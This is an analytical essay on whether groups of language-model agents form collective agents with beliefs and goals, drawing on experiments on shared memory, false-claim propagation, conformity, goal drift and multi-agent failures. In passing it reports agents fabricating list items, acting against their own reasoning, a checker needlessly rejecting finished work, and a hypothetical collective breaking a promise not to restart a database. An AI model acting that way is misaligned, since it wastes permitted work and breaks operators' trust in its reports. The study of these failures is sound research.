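Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether the members of a group together carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose a lamp lights only when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is independently as likely to be up as down. Someone who sees only one switch can do no better than guess whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both can work it out, so the switches carry *synergistic* information about the lamp. Two thermometers in the same room that always agree carry *redundant* information about the temperature. Information that only one part carries is *unique*. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information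 about the outcomes that matter for its task.

Riedl had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each copy proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all use the same strategy, they are likely to fail. For example, if the target is 234 and all ten guess 25, the total of 250 is too high. If they all then guess 12, the total of 120 is too low. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 234 only if some copies guess higher than others.

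Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, the copies received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the persona condition, each copy also received a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, the copies received characters and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its members:

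S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

Here V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_k,t is how far member k's guess in that round was from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. S is therefore positive if the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's guess provides separately. A second measure tests for synergy in pairs of members, and a third measures how well three members together predict the group's next error.

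When Riedl pooled the groups, the first measure was above zero in all three conditions. The third was above zero only in the theory-of-mind condition, where members also differed most consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind instruction turns a collection of individuals into a collective. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to coordinate.

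The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. On the first measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, so the finding depends on the pooled tests. The pairwise measure is also sensitive to the analysis. For the main results, Riedl sorts guesses into two levels. With three levels, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones that showed no synergy after a correction for trends over time, but the only ones that showed it in a comparison with simulated players that search without coordinating. Riedl regards the second comparison as stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data.

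The theory-of-mind groups weren't significantly more successful at the game either. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl attributes this to members needing to share a goal as well as contribute to it in different ways.

Riedl's first measure might distinguish a planner-led system from a more distributed one, which the single-agent test can't do. If the planner's state alone predicts the next response time as well as the state of the whole service does, S is zero or negative. But S also falls when the members share information. If the planner and all three workers each have the current response time, the formula subtracts that information four times. A collective could therefore get a low score because its members share information well. Riedl and Rosas similarly point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised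 parts can provide only redundant information, so copies of one model need different contexts or roles to produce any synergy.

### How the tests relate to the three conditions

Neither group test checks separately for beliefs and goals. Jørgensen and colleagues test for motivation and processing together, by checking whether the group adapts its behaviour to keep maximising the same utility, an approach they describe as black-box. In the version they mainly use, the agent responds to the actual state of the world, so false beliefs aren't represented separately. If the web service's first worker adds 20 milliseconds to every measurement, we can't distinguish the resulting false belief from a hidden goal unless we intervene on the measurements themselves.

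Riedl's measures concern integration, which is less closely related to the three conditions. The two switches carry synergistic information about the lamp, but they have no goal and can't revise anything. Riedl similarly warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems. Nor does an agent need synergy among its members, because a group under a fixed dictator could meet all three conditions without it.

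Tests of single systems have begun to cover internal activity as well as behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model that has to find its way to a goal on a grid. It compares the model's moves with the best possible ones and checks whether information relevant to the goal can be read from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. For a collective, the places to check would include the shared memory and the messages between members, as well as the activity inside each model.

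## Experiments on the beliefs and goals of AI collectives

Researchers have begun to experiment on groups of language models by dividing facts among the members, cutting off a shared memory or adding members whose positions never change. Few of these experiments set out to test for group agency, so in each case we have to work out whether the result shows a state of the collective or only a pattern in its members.

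### The members on their own

It is disputed whether even a single language model has beliefs. List discusses the objection that a model's answers don't reflect stable internal states, because it may contradict itself when users reword a question. He answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model that learned only to predict text may have formed beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. For example, knowing where Prague and Toronto are makes it easier to complete a sentence about travelling from one to the other. Whether AI systems have beliefs is therefore "largely an empirical matter", as List quotes them saying.

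As evidence, List cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of places and dates inside language models. They found some that stayed the same when the prompt changed, and even single neurons that reliably encoded coordinates in space or time. This partly answers the objection about inconsistency. But a model could have a state that encodes where Toronto is without using it. As with the post office's closing time, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether all the answers that depend on it change to match.

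Such experiments are easier with language agents, which keep many of their candidate beliefs and goals as sentences in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He likewise defines belief by how one would act to satisfy one's desires. We therefore can't test for a belief without assuming something about goals, or the reverse. In the simulated village, Isabella asked the other characters what they would like to do at her party and used their answers in her plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the party connects her many conversations that day. An experimenter could also delete the sentence about the party to see whether the invitations stop.

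There is also some evidence that single agents keep the goals people give them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports on agents that had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Earlier work had found that agents under pressure could drift away from a goal over a long task. The more recent agents mostly kept to their goal under such pressure, although contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals, according to the paper's subtitle. The paper also describes a subtler risk, that an agent mistakes a step towards its goal for the goal itself. For example, an agent with a research project to finish might keep reviewing the literature indefinitely.

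Steady members make a collective more useful, but they also make it harder to show that the collective has a goal of its own. Similarly, a company with honest employees can seem to have a policy of honesty when it has none.

### Facts that no member has in full

Social psychologists have long used *hidden-profile* tasks to study how groups pool what they know. All members receive some common facts, which favour a wrong answer, and each receives a fact that nobody else has. Together, these unshared facts reveal the right answer. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

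In one task, four agents have to choose between three places of safety. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts imply that the bridge will flood. The other two agents have facts that count against the tunnel to East Town in the same way, so the group should choose North Hill. None of the agents knows that the others have different information.

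Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single model that had all the facts. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, but a single copy of that model with all the facts reached 98.1 per cent.

The researchers then changed how the agents communicated, using 18 of the tasks:

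| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing key facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard to solve by ordinary discussion, since groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent on the whole benchmark. Even so, the choice of tasks cannot explain differences this large. The models could use the facts once they had them, but they often failed to mention them.

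Before the discussion, the four agents hold all the information needed to conclude that the bridge will flood. On a functionalist view, the collective does not yet believe this, because nothing it does depends on the two facts *together*.

The last row of the table doesn't show a belief of the collective either. Once every agent has stated its facts, each has the complete set and can work out the answer alone. HiddenBench averages the scores of the members' final answers, so a high score may mean only that four agents have separately reached the same conclusion.

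The third row is better evidence about the collective. Nobody told the agents that their information differed or made them reveal all of it. They only had to share one or two relevant facts in each round and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The models and the facts were the same as in ordinary discussion, so any explanation of why one group chose North Hill and another didn't has to include how each group worked. The ability to combine evidence came partly from the procedure. This partly meets the processing condition, although each group made only one decision and never had to revise it.

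More discussion or more members won't necessarily help, as *Consilience* (2026) also concludes. On three of the tasks, groups using GPT-4.1 got 23.3 per cent right after 15 rounds of discussion but 13.3 per cent after 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though Li, Naito and Shirado used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

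People have the same difficulty. On the three tasks that human groups also did, people scored 38.5 per cent after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start. We usually still consider a committee an agent when one of its members fails to mention something important. A collective that often fails in this way can still have beliefs, but only about what its members happen to bring up.

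### Sharing, separating and corrupting the memory

The agents in HiddenBench know that they are in a discussion. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) removed that knowledge in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short sums to do and a shared store for intermediate results, but the instructions described the store as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents needed each other's results.

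In one run, the first of these two agents had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and the second the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Each wrote its sum into the store, looked at the store again, found an entry with the name of the missing value, and correctly answered 1,326.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs, and a second researcher who rebuilt the experiment from a written description got 50 of 50. In a follow-up, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. Joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in the original version and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one, so the agents had clearly been passing information through the shared store.

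The result also depended on the agents' small habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 30 of 40 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed in all 50 of theirs. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down intermediate results. When the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which an Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 to 1. The agents still checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partners had written to it.

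The entry "39" functioned partly as a belief, since one agent produced it and another relied on it for its answer. But each agent took the notes it was reading to be its own. Pettit's 2023 account requires members to foresee that they are contributing to something together, which these agents couldn't do. The four agents also had no goal specific to their group, because two of them were doing unrelated sums. The experiment shows that a representation can be spread across several models without any of them knowing it, but not that the representation belongs to an agent.

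Even when an agent reads another's entry, the entry may not affect its answer. The other two agents both had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both stored their answers under the name "eighth_term", so one agent's 77 replaced the other's 52. The agent that had written 52 read 77, noted that it was incorrect and submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues counted this as one agent reading another's entry, but they warn that their count doesn't show that a read was relevant or intended.

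In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a shared memory contains a false claim. They ran teams of six agents for six rounds. Each agent read its own sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims to add to the memory. Afterwards, a separate model answered a question using only the memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this model repeated the claim in 97 to 99 per cent of tests. This was true for all four models they used, including Claude Opus 5.

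We should expect a high figure, because the model that answered had no other information. A worker in a real system could check some entries itself. The experiment is more useful for showing how the falsehoods entered the memory. An agent may read a claim in the memory, reword it and propose it again, and the repetition then looks like independent support. For example, if the second worker in the web service writes that the disk is full, and the third reads this and writes "disk space exhausted", the planner may think that two workers independently found the same fault.

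Li, Wang and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which claims to admit. One rule admitted a claim only if it had fresh support from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicted it. With this rule, the answering model gave the false answer in 6 to 9 per cent of tests, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that still let it answer most questions. Another rule required two independent sources after removing near-duplicates. It excluded most false claims, but an even larger share of the true ones.

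The same agents therefore produced a more or less accurate memory depending on the rule for admitting claims, which belonged to none of them. A belief must follow the evidence, and this rule largely determined how well the memory did so. The memory's accuracy thus depended partly on the collective's organisation, just as a newspaper's depends on its rules about sources as well as on its reporters. However, the rule never led to a right answer in scenarios that required combining a background fact with a later one.

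False beliefs can also spread without a common record. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to shared false memories of facts anyone could verify, especially on specialised subjects. If ten agents each come to misremember a date because the others do, there are ten false beliefs with a common cause, and "the group misremembers" is a convenient summary of them. Showing that the group also has the belief would require finding something it does as a group because of the wrong date.

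### Preferences that appear in a crowd

A collective can also end up favouring something that its members don't favour individually. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a *naming game* in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters and doesn't know how large the population is. Its only aim is to score points, and nobody asks the population to agree on a word.

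Populations usually agreed anyway. Flint and colleagues tried 11 pairs of words, chosen because models tend to be biased about them, on populations of 24 copies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B. They compared the word that a model prefers when its memory is empty with the word that its population settles on, and found three kinds of difference:

- Interaction can amplify a preference. Llama already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and its populations settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
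- It can create one. A single copy of GPT-4o is neutral between "White" and "African", but its populations tend to settle on "African".
- It can overturn one. A single copy of Llama prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

The size of a population strongly affects how consistently it settles on the same option. Populations of three copies of GPT-4o settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for 10 copies, 98.1 per cent for 100 and effectively 100 per cent for 1,000. A few lucky matches early on can decide the result either way in a small population, but in a large one luck averages out and the result depends on a slight tendency in how agents respond to their encounters.

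In these simulations, the researchers drew the agents' choices from a table instead of calling the models. An agent can remember zero to five encounters, and each encounter has four possible combinations of words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers had recorded in the table how likely the model was to pick each word. The outcomes closely matched those of direct runs with the models.

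The table helps to explain how a preference can be overturned. What the researchers call the individual preference is the entry for an empty memory, but an agent's later choices come from the other 1,364 entries, which may favor the other option. Llama does prefer "straight", but that preference concerns only its first move. The reversal comes from how the members respond to one another, and someone who had the whole table could work it out.

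When a population always settles on "African", the shared preference is a real pattern at the level of the population, but it isn't a goal. The population does show something like corrective action. The mathematical analysis by Flint and colleagues implies that, for most models and pairs of words, if a few agents in a settled population switched to the other word, the population would bring them back. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. No agent knows how many others use each word, and no component keeps count or acts on the result, whereas the members in Riedl's guessing game at least learned whether their total was too high. If the points went to agents that picked different words, the agreement would presumably disappear, and nothing in the population would try to restore it.

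It could become part of one in a different system. Suppose the workers in a large web service settle in this way on adding indexes as their usual repair, although each was neutral between indexes and stored results. Like the models' reluctance to delete data, this habit would be the collective's own policy only if other components corrected departures from it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups in which the members do see the overall state. One agent at a time learns the opinions of all the others and says which of two opinions it supports. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the results well in almost every case. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

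P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where m is the number of agents that support the first opinion minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. β (beta) measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, h measures their own bias towards the first opinion, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose 5 of 50 agents support the first opinion, so m is −0.8, and let β be 2. If the agents have a slight bias towards the first opinion, with h = 0.1, the next agent chooses it with a probability of 6 per cent. This is less than its current share of 10 per cent, so the minority shrinks, and the group stays with an opinion that its members are biased against. If h is 0.5, the probability is 23 per cent, so the minority grows until it wins.

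De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents moved the majority in one group of 50, and the majority did not move back after they were removed. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Thirty-five is not a small number relative to 50, although the paper's abstract says that small numbers of agents can tip a group.

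This result comes closer to showing a state of the collective than the naming game does. Two groups with the same members can hold opposite opinions because their histories differ, although no member remembers them. The past is recorded only in the current distribution of opinions, which every agent reads and acts on. De Marzo and colleagues compare this to a magnet that stays magnetised after the field is gone.

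A magnet doesn't have beliefs, though, and the comparison suggests that this group may not either. The agents receive no evidence about the question, so only more opinions can change the group's opinion, and they do nothing with their answer except state it. The experiment shows that a group can retain something its members have forgotten, which a group agent often needs to do, but this group doesn't retain a belief that responds to evidence or a goal that leads to action.

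### Keeping an assigned goal

An operator will mostly want to know whether a collective keeps the goal it was given. There is much less evidence about this than about pooling facts or forming conventions.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a collective can lose sight of its task without any member behaving oddly. Each member has a temporary subgoal, such as finding evidence or checking an answer, and one of these may come to dominate. A common example is a checker that rejects results that already meet the requirements, because its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt. In the web service, this might be a worker that keeps asking for more measurements after the response time has been at 150 milliseconds for an hour.

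The collective has still kept its goal if the planner notices that the service is fast enough and ends the checks, despite the checker's lapse. But if the checks go on all night and the planner ignores a new fault in the meantime, the checker's subgoal has replaced the collective's goal.

*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that nearly half of long-running agents could deteriorate in some way, with a 42 per cent fall in their task completion rate. These figures come from a simulation rather than months of observing real systems, so they are better read as a description of a possible problem than as a measurement. The stock-trading results are firmer, but they concern single agents. They don't show whether a group would keep its goal, because steady agents can lose the group's goal by all giving way to a majority, as the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups often did, and unsteady agents can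 preserve it if they drift at different times and correct one another.

A researcher could test this directly with a fairly easy experiment: give the web service its 200-millisecond target, then for a week add several workers that say in every report that 300 milliseconds is good enough. After removing them, the researcher would slow the service to 250 milliseconds and see whether the collective repairs it. For comparison, a planner working alone would read the same reports for the same week. If both return to 200 milliseconds, the planner's own steadiness could explain the result. If the lone planner accepts 250 milliseconds, but in the collective another component finds the mismatch with the operator's instruction and gets the planner to resume repairs, then the goal persisted because of how the parts were connected.

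## How inconsistent a system can be and still be an agent

In the experiments, groups of language models overlooked facts that their members held, and members gave way to majorities without evidence. Committees of people do the same, yet we still say they have beliefs and goals. A theory of group agency therefore needs a standard of minimal rationality, meaning the least consistency and responsiveness to evidence that a system needs to be an agent.

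### Why agency takes some rationality

When the web service's collective adds an index, we can explain this by its belief that a query is slow and its goal of keeping the service fast. Another collective might respond to a slowdown by adding an index, deleting it, pausing the database and sending the operator a list of public holidays, in a different order each time and regardless of what the logs contain. No belief or goal would help us understand why it sent the list or predict what it would do next.

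To count a collective as an agent, we need one fairly stable set of beliefs and goals that fits a long stretch of its behaviour, including behaviour we hadn't seen when we ascribed them. An interpreter who may invent a new desire for every act can explain any behaviour, for example by saying that the collective wanted an index at ten o'clock and had stopped wanting it by five past. In the same way, a rock counts as an agent if every outcome has a utility of 5.

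We can say that a collective wrongly believes a disk is full only if it acts as though the disk were full, for example by clearing it. So an agent can often be wrong, but most of its behaviour has to make sense in light of its beliefs, or we couldn't tell which mistakes it was making.

### Why agency can't take perfect rationality

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in 1981, and in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), that no real system could meet an ideal standard, because none could check even a modest set of beliefs for consistency. The obvious way to check is to go through every combination of true and false until one makes all the beliefs true. Each added proposition doubles the number of combinations, so beliefs built from 10 independent propositions have 1,024, and beliefs built from 100 have about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a trillion combinations every second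 could need 40 billion years to go through that many, about three times the age of the universe.

There are faster methods, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Such a method would refute P ≠ NP, a conjecture that many regard as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. But many sets of beliefs are easy to check because the beliefs have little to do with each other. For example, whether disk 4 is full has no bearing on whether the home page has a spelling mistake. So the argument shows only that no system can guarantee consistency whatever it comes to believe, not that a system can never be consistent. A definition of agency that required this guarantee would exclude every human being.

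Memory also limits how consistent an agent can be. Cherniak (1983) objects that philosophers have almost always idealised what an agent can remember, and gives W. V. Quine's influential model of human belief as an example. People can bring only a few of their beliefs to mind at once, so two conflicting beliefs may coexist for years. Similarly, an AI planner can compare two entries in the shared memory only if the program puts both into its prompt.

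Cherniak's alternative is that an agent must draw some of the conclusions its beliefs support and remove some of its inconsistencies, but need not do so for all of them. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, distinguish three conditions that help make this more precise. Applied to beliefs, *consistency* means that the beliefs can all be true together, *completeness* that the system has a view on every question, and *closedness* that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs.

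Falling short of closedness can even protect an agent. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If a system believed both that disk 4 was full and that it wasn't, and drew every conclusion that followed, it would also believe that it should delete all its customers' orders. Real agents keep functioning despite contradictory beliefs partly because they draw only a few conclusions at a time.

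### Pettit's two allowances

One of Pettit's two allowances for failure is for unfavourable conditions, as when the robot knocks a glass off the edge of the table. Similarly, if the server that stores the logs is down for an hour, the collective's failure to find the slow query doesn't count against its being an agent.

But suppose the log server is down every afternoon. The outage is then part of the collective's normal environment, and a collective that never looks for another source of information is failing in normal conditions. Pettit requires independent criteria for what counts as normal. These could come from the collective's design or from the conditions in which it has mostly operated, but someone would have to set them before the failures occurred.

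His other allowance is for systems that reason, which may qualify as agents if they can recognise their inconsistencies and correct them when someone challenges them. A company whose sales plan and factory plan give different delivery dates may qualify this way if it changes one of the plans once a manager points out the conflict. The robot can't qualify this way because it can't consider whether its beliefs fit together, so it has to be reliable in the first place.

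In an AI collective, the challenge might come from the operator, a worker or a program that compares entries in the shared memory. The correction has to change whatever guides the collective's behaviour. If the planner replies that the disk was never full but the third worker keeps clearing it, the correction has changed only the planner's reply.

### What to compare a model's contradictions with

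Researchers can test a single model by asking it the same question in different words, or logically related questions, and comparing the answers. They then need to compare the results with how a system with no beliefs would do. A system that answered yes or no by coin toss would contradict itself half the time when asked whether a disk is full and then whether it is not full. A model that contradicts itself on 5 per cent of such pairs is inconsistent, but it is much closer to having a belief than to guessing.

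Preferences allow a similar test. A model choosing a repair might prefer an index to stored results, stored results to a restart, and a restart to an index. These preferences form a circle, so they don't determine which repair is best. Dietrich and colleagues prove that standard conditions on preferences correspond to the logical conditions they use, so a circle of this kind is closely related to a contradiction. Three options allow eight patterns of choice between pairs, two of which are circles, so random choices would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time.

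Some instability is harmless. A model that chooses the index over the restart 55 times out of 100 may be close to indifferent. A model that always chooses whichever repair the question mentions first is more worrying, because we can predict its choice without knowing anything about its goals for the repair.

Even a model with many such faults could belong to a fairly rational collective, if other components catch its contradictions. Checkers that are each consistent can also form an inconsistent collective, because their majority votes can conflict. So to judge how consistent a collective is, we need evidence about the collective itself.

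### How AI collectives fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of runs from seven systems that do programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems failed at between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Six experts read 150 of the records closely to identify kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled most of the records.

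The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Adding up the shares in each category puts 44 per cent of the failures in system design, 32 per cent in misalignment between agents and 24 per cent in checking the work. One run can contain several failures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counts runs instead of failures. The three categories appear in 58.1, 53.3 and 55.2 per cent of the same 1,642 runs, and 75.3 per cent of runs contain at least one failure.

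Cemri and colleagues wanted to help engineers, so their categories concern where a fault arises. For agency, the more important division is between failures of rationality and failures of skill. A system lacks skill if it attempts something sensible, given its beliefs and goals, and doesn't manage it. It is irrational if it disregards evidence that it has, or acts against its own beliefs and goals. The six most common kinds of failure could be sorted like this:

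| Failure | Share of failures | Rationality or skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% | Rationality, if the collective had a record that the step was done |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Rationality |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% | Rationality, if it had the evidence |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% | Skill if it misunderstood them, rationality if it ignored them |
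| Checking the work incorrectly | 9.1% | Mostly skill |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Rationality, if it had reason to doubt the work |

The first three rows add up to 41 per cent, so a large share of the failures may concern rationality, but the labels alone aren't enough to judge each case. For example, it is sensible for an agent to repeat a search because the website timed out. If an agent decides to check a disk and then restarts a server instead, the failure lies within that one agent, although Cemri and colleagues list it under misalignment between agents.

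Other failures are clearly failures of skill. *MASLab* (2025) examines a system called AgentVerse, in which a model must first choose a set number of agents and list them in a particular format. With a fairly small model, 57.44 per cent of the system's errors on a set of mathematics problems were format errors, which kept it from giving any answer. Such errors don't show that the system has no beliefs, just as filling in a form wrongly doesn't show that a person has none.

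Cemri and colleagues' figures also need to be read with some caution because the models they studied are now old. The labelling model agreed well with human experts but missed about a quarter of the failures they found. The figures also provide little evidence about conflicts in a shared memory, such as two workers overwriting each other's entries. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports searching 600 of the runs for one type of conflict over shared data and finding none. It explains that the 14 kinds of failure concern tasks, not simultaneous changes to shared data.

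### Who corrects the errors

Pettit's second allowance depends more on what happens after an error than on how many errors there are. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to search 1,828 records, 1,048 of them from Cemri and colleagues' collection, for local errors that didn't decide the outcome of a run by themselves. The model found at least one in 54.3 per cent of successful runs and 75.2 per cent of failed ones.

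The most common type, at 24.5 per cent, was tool failure, often caused by something in the environment, such as a blocked page. Pettit's allowance for unfavourable conditions may cover many of these, but it doesn't cover the 15.3 per cent in which an agent made something up, such as a list item that wasn't in the source.

Of the 3,044 errors, 1,114 were trivial or ended in some uninformative way, such as a mechanical retry. The other 1,930 divide as follows:

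- The agent that made the error corrected it or found a way around it in 1,054 cases (55 per cent).
- A planner or another agent dealt with it in 340 cases (18 per cent).
- Nobody repaired it, and the collective carried it forward, in 536 cases (28 per cent).

Huang and colleagues conclude that coordination between agents contributes substantially to resolving errors. But agents corrected their own errors about three times as often as other agents corrected them. Self-corrections show that the *members* can reason. The 340 cases in which another agent corrected the error are better evidence about the collective, although a planner made 298 of those corrections, and we might credit these to the planner alone.

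Huang and colleagues also reran some failed runs from the point of an error, with the faulty step corrected. In MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, 47.2 per cent of these runs then succeeded, compared with 1 per cent when the error was left in. For Magentic-One, the system with the two ledgers, the figures were 7.6 and 2.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. MetaGPT's other steps seem to have responded properly to the corrected step. However, a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections, and some of the improvement may come from its knowledge of the questions.

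More capable models don't automatically check one another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied over 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents kept sending the same request after getting the answer "unavailable". One shopping agent was told an item would be back in stock in 18 days, noticed the warehouse's list showed units available, and abandoned the purchase anyway.

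The agents in that study worked for different people or organisations, so a disagreement between a buyer and a seller wasn't a group agent contradicting itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues also identify which failures occur but make no claims about how often. But the shopping agent shows that a system can recognise a contradiction without correcting anything. In their runs, checking happened only where the rules of the interaction forced it, for example through a program that compared two results and rejected them if they differed. Engineers can build such a program into a collective, which would make it more consistent than its members would on their own.

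### Three difficult cases

Contradictions among the workers count least against a collective being an agent. The second worker may report that disk 4 is full while the third, relying on an hour-old reading, reports that it is half empty. If the planner has the disk measured again and bases the repair plan on the result, the collective has a single view of the disk, which it reached partly through the disagreement.

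But a planner can keep its plan consistent by ignoring every report that doesn't fit, so a consistent plan isn't enough. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another example, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both groups responded badly to evidence, even if neither contradicted itself. A collective with some unresolved contradictions may be more rational than one that removes them by ignoring evidence.

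A collective that seems to contradict itself across sessions is harder to judge. It might tell the operator on Tuesday that the old backups are safe to delete, then refuse to delete them on Friday because they are the only copies. The two answers are consistent if another set of backups failed on Wednesday. But if only the wording of the operator's question changed, at least one answer didn't depend on the evidence.

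Whether this counts against the collective depends on what connects the sessions. If the program erases everything on Tuesday night, the sessions may belong to two separate agents, as with the planner without lasting memory, and neither contradicts itself. But then the operator can't rely on a lasting agent that knows about the backups. If Tuesday's answer is still in shared memory and the planner doesn't consult it, the collective has failed by its own standards. A hospital whose day and night shifts follow opposite rules on visitors has the same fault, but it is still an agent because its shifts share so much else, such as patient records and medicine.

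The last case is a collective that admits its errors and repeats them. It restarts the database at noon, agrees when challenged that it had promised not to, and does the same the next day. Pettit's allowance for reasoning doesn't cover this case, because it requires the collective to correct its errors as well as recognise them. A person who keeps breaking a resolution to stop smoking often does something about it, such as hiding the cigarettes or holding out a little longer each time. The operator could look for similar effects in the collective, such as delaying its restarts or asking for permission first. If the admission changes nothing, it gives us no reason to ascribe a belief that noon restarts are wrong.

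That doesn't stop the collective from being an agent. It may still find and repair slow queries, and we may still need its belief about the query and its goal of a fast service to explain why it restarts the database.

### A less arbitrary threshold

To judge whether a system is consistent enough to be an agent, we can consider only the contradictions that affect what it does. Two entries that disagree about whether the backups are safe could lead to the loss of the data, while two that disagree about the date of an old repair may never matter. Requiring a fixed share of beliefs to be consistent, such as 90 per cent, wouldn't work because the percentage would depend on how we counted them. We can count "disk 4 is full" as one belief or as several, about the disk, its capacity and its contents.

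There might also be a fixed minimum of logical ability that every agent needs. Cherniak allows that creatures may differ in which inferences they find easy, so no particular inference is compulsory for all of them. *The Universality of Logic* replies that every rational creature has some logical abilities in common. If so, an agent couldn't lack those abilities, however good it was at others. One might be the ability to infer "disk 4 is full" from "disk 4 is full and the query is slow". A system that could never do this would hardly have understood the first sentence. But such a minimum would exclude very few systems, and it wouldn't tell us how often a system has to use its abilities.

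An experiment could help show how much of a collective's rationality comes from its organisation and how much from a single component, such as a planner. The operator would first write down which conditions count as normal, then place 100 contradictions in the shared memory, each of which would lead to a wrong repair if missed. The operator would count how many the collective resolves in time, how many the same components resolve when the program no longer passes messages between them, and how many the planner resolves alone. If the collective resolves 70, the disconnected components 20 and the planner 65, the system is fairly rational, but nearly all of its rationality is the planner's. If the planner instead resolves only 25 and the other results are the same, the organisation contributes a great deal.

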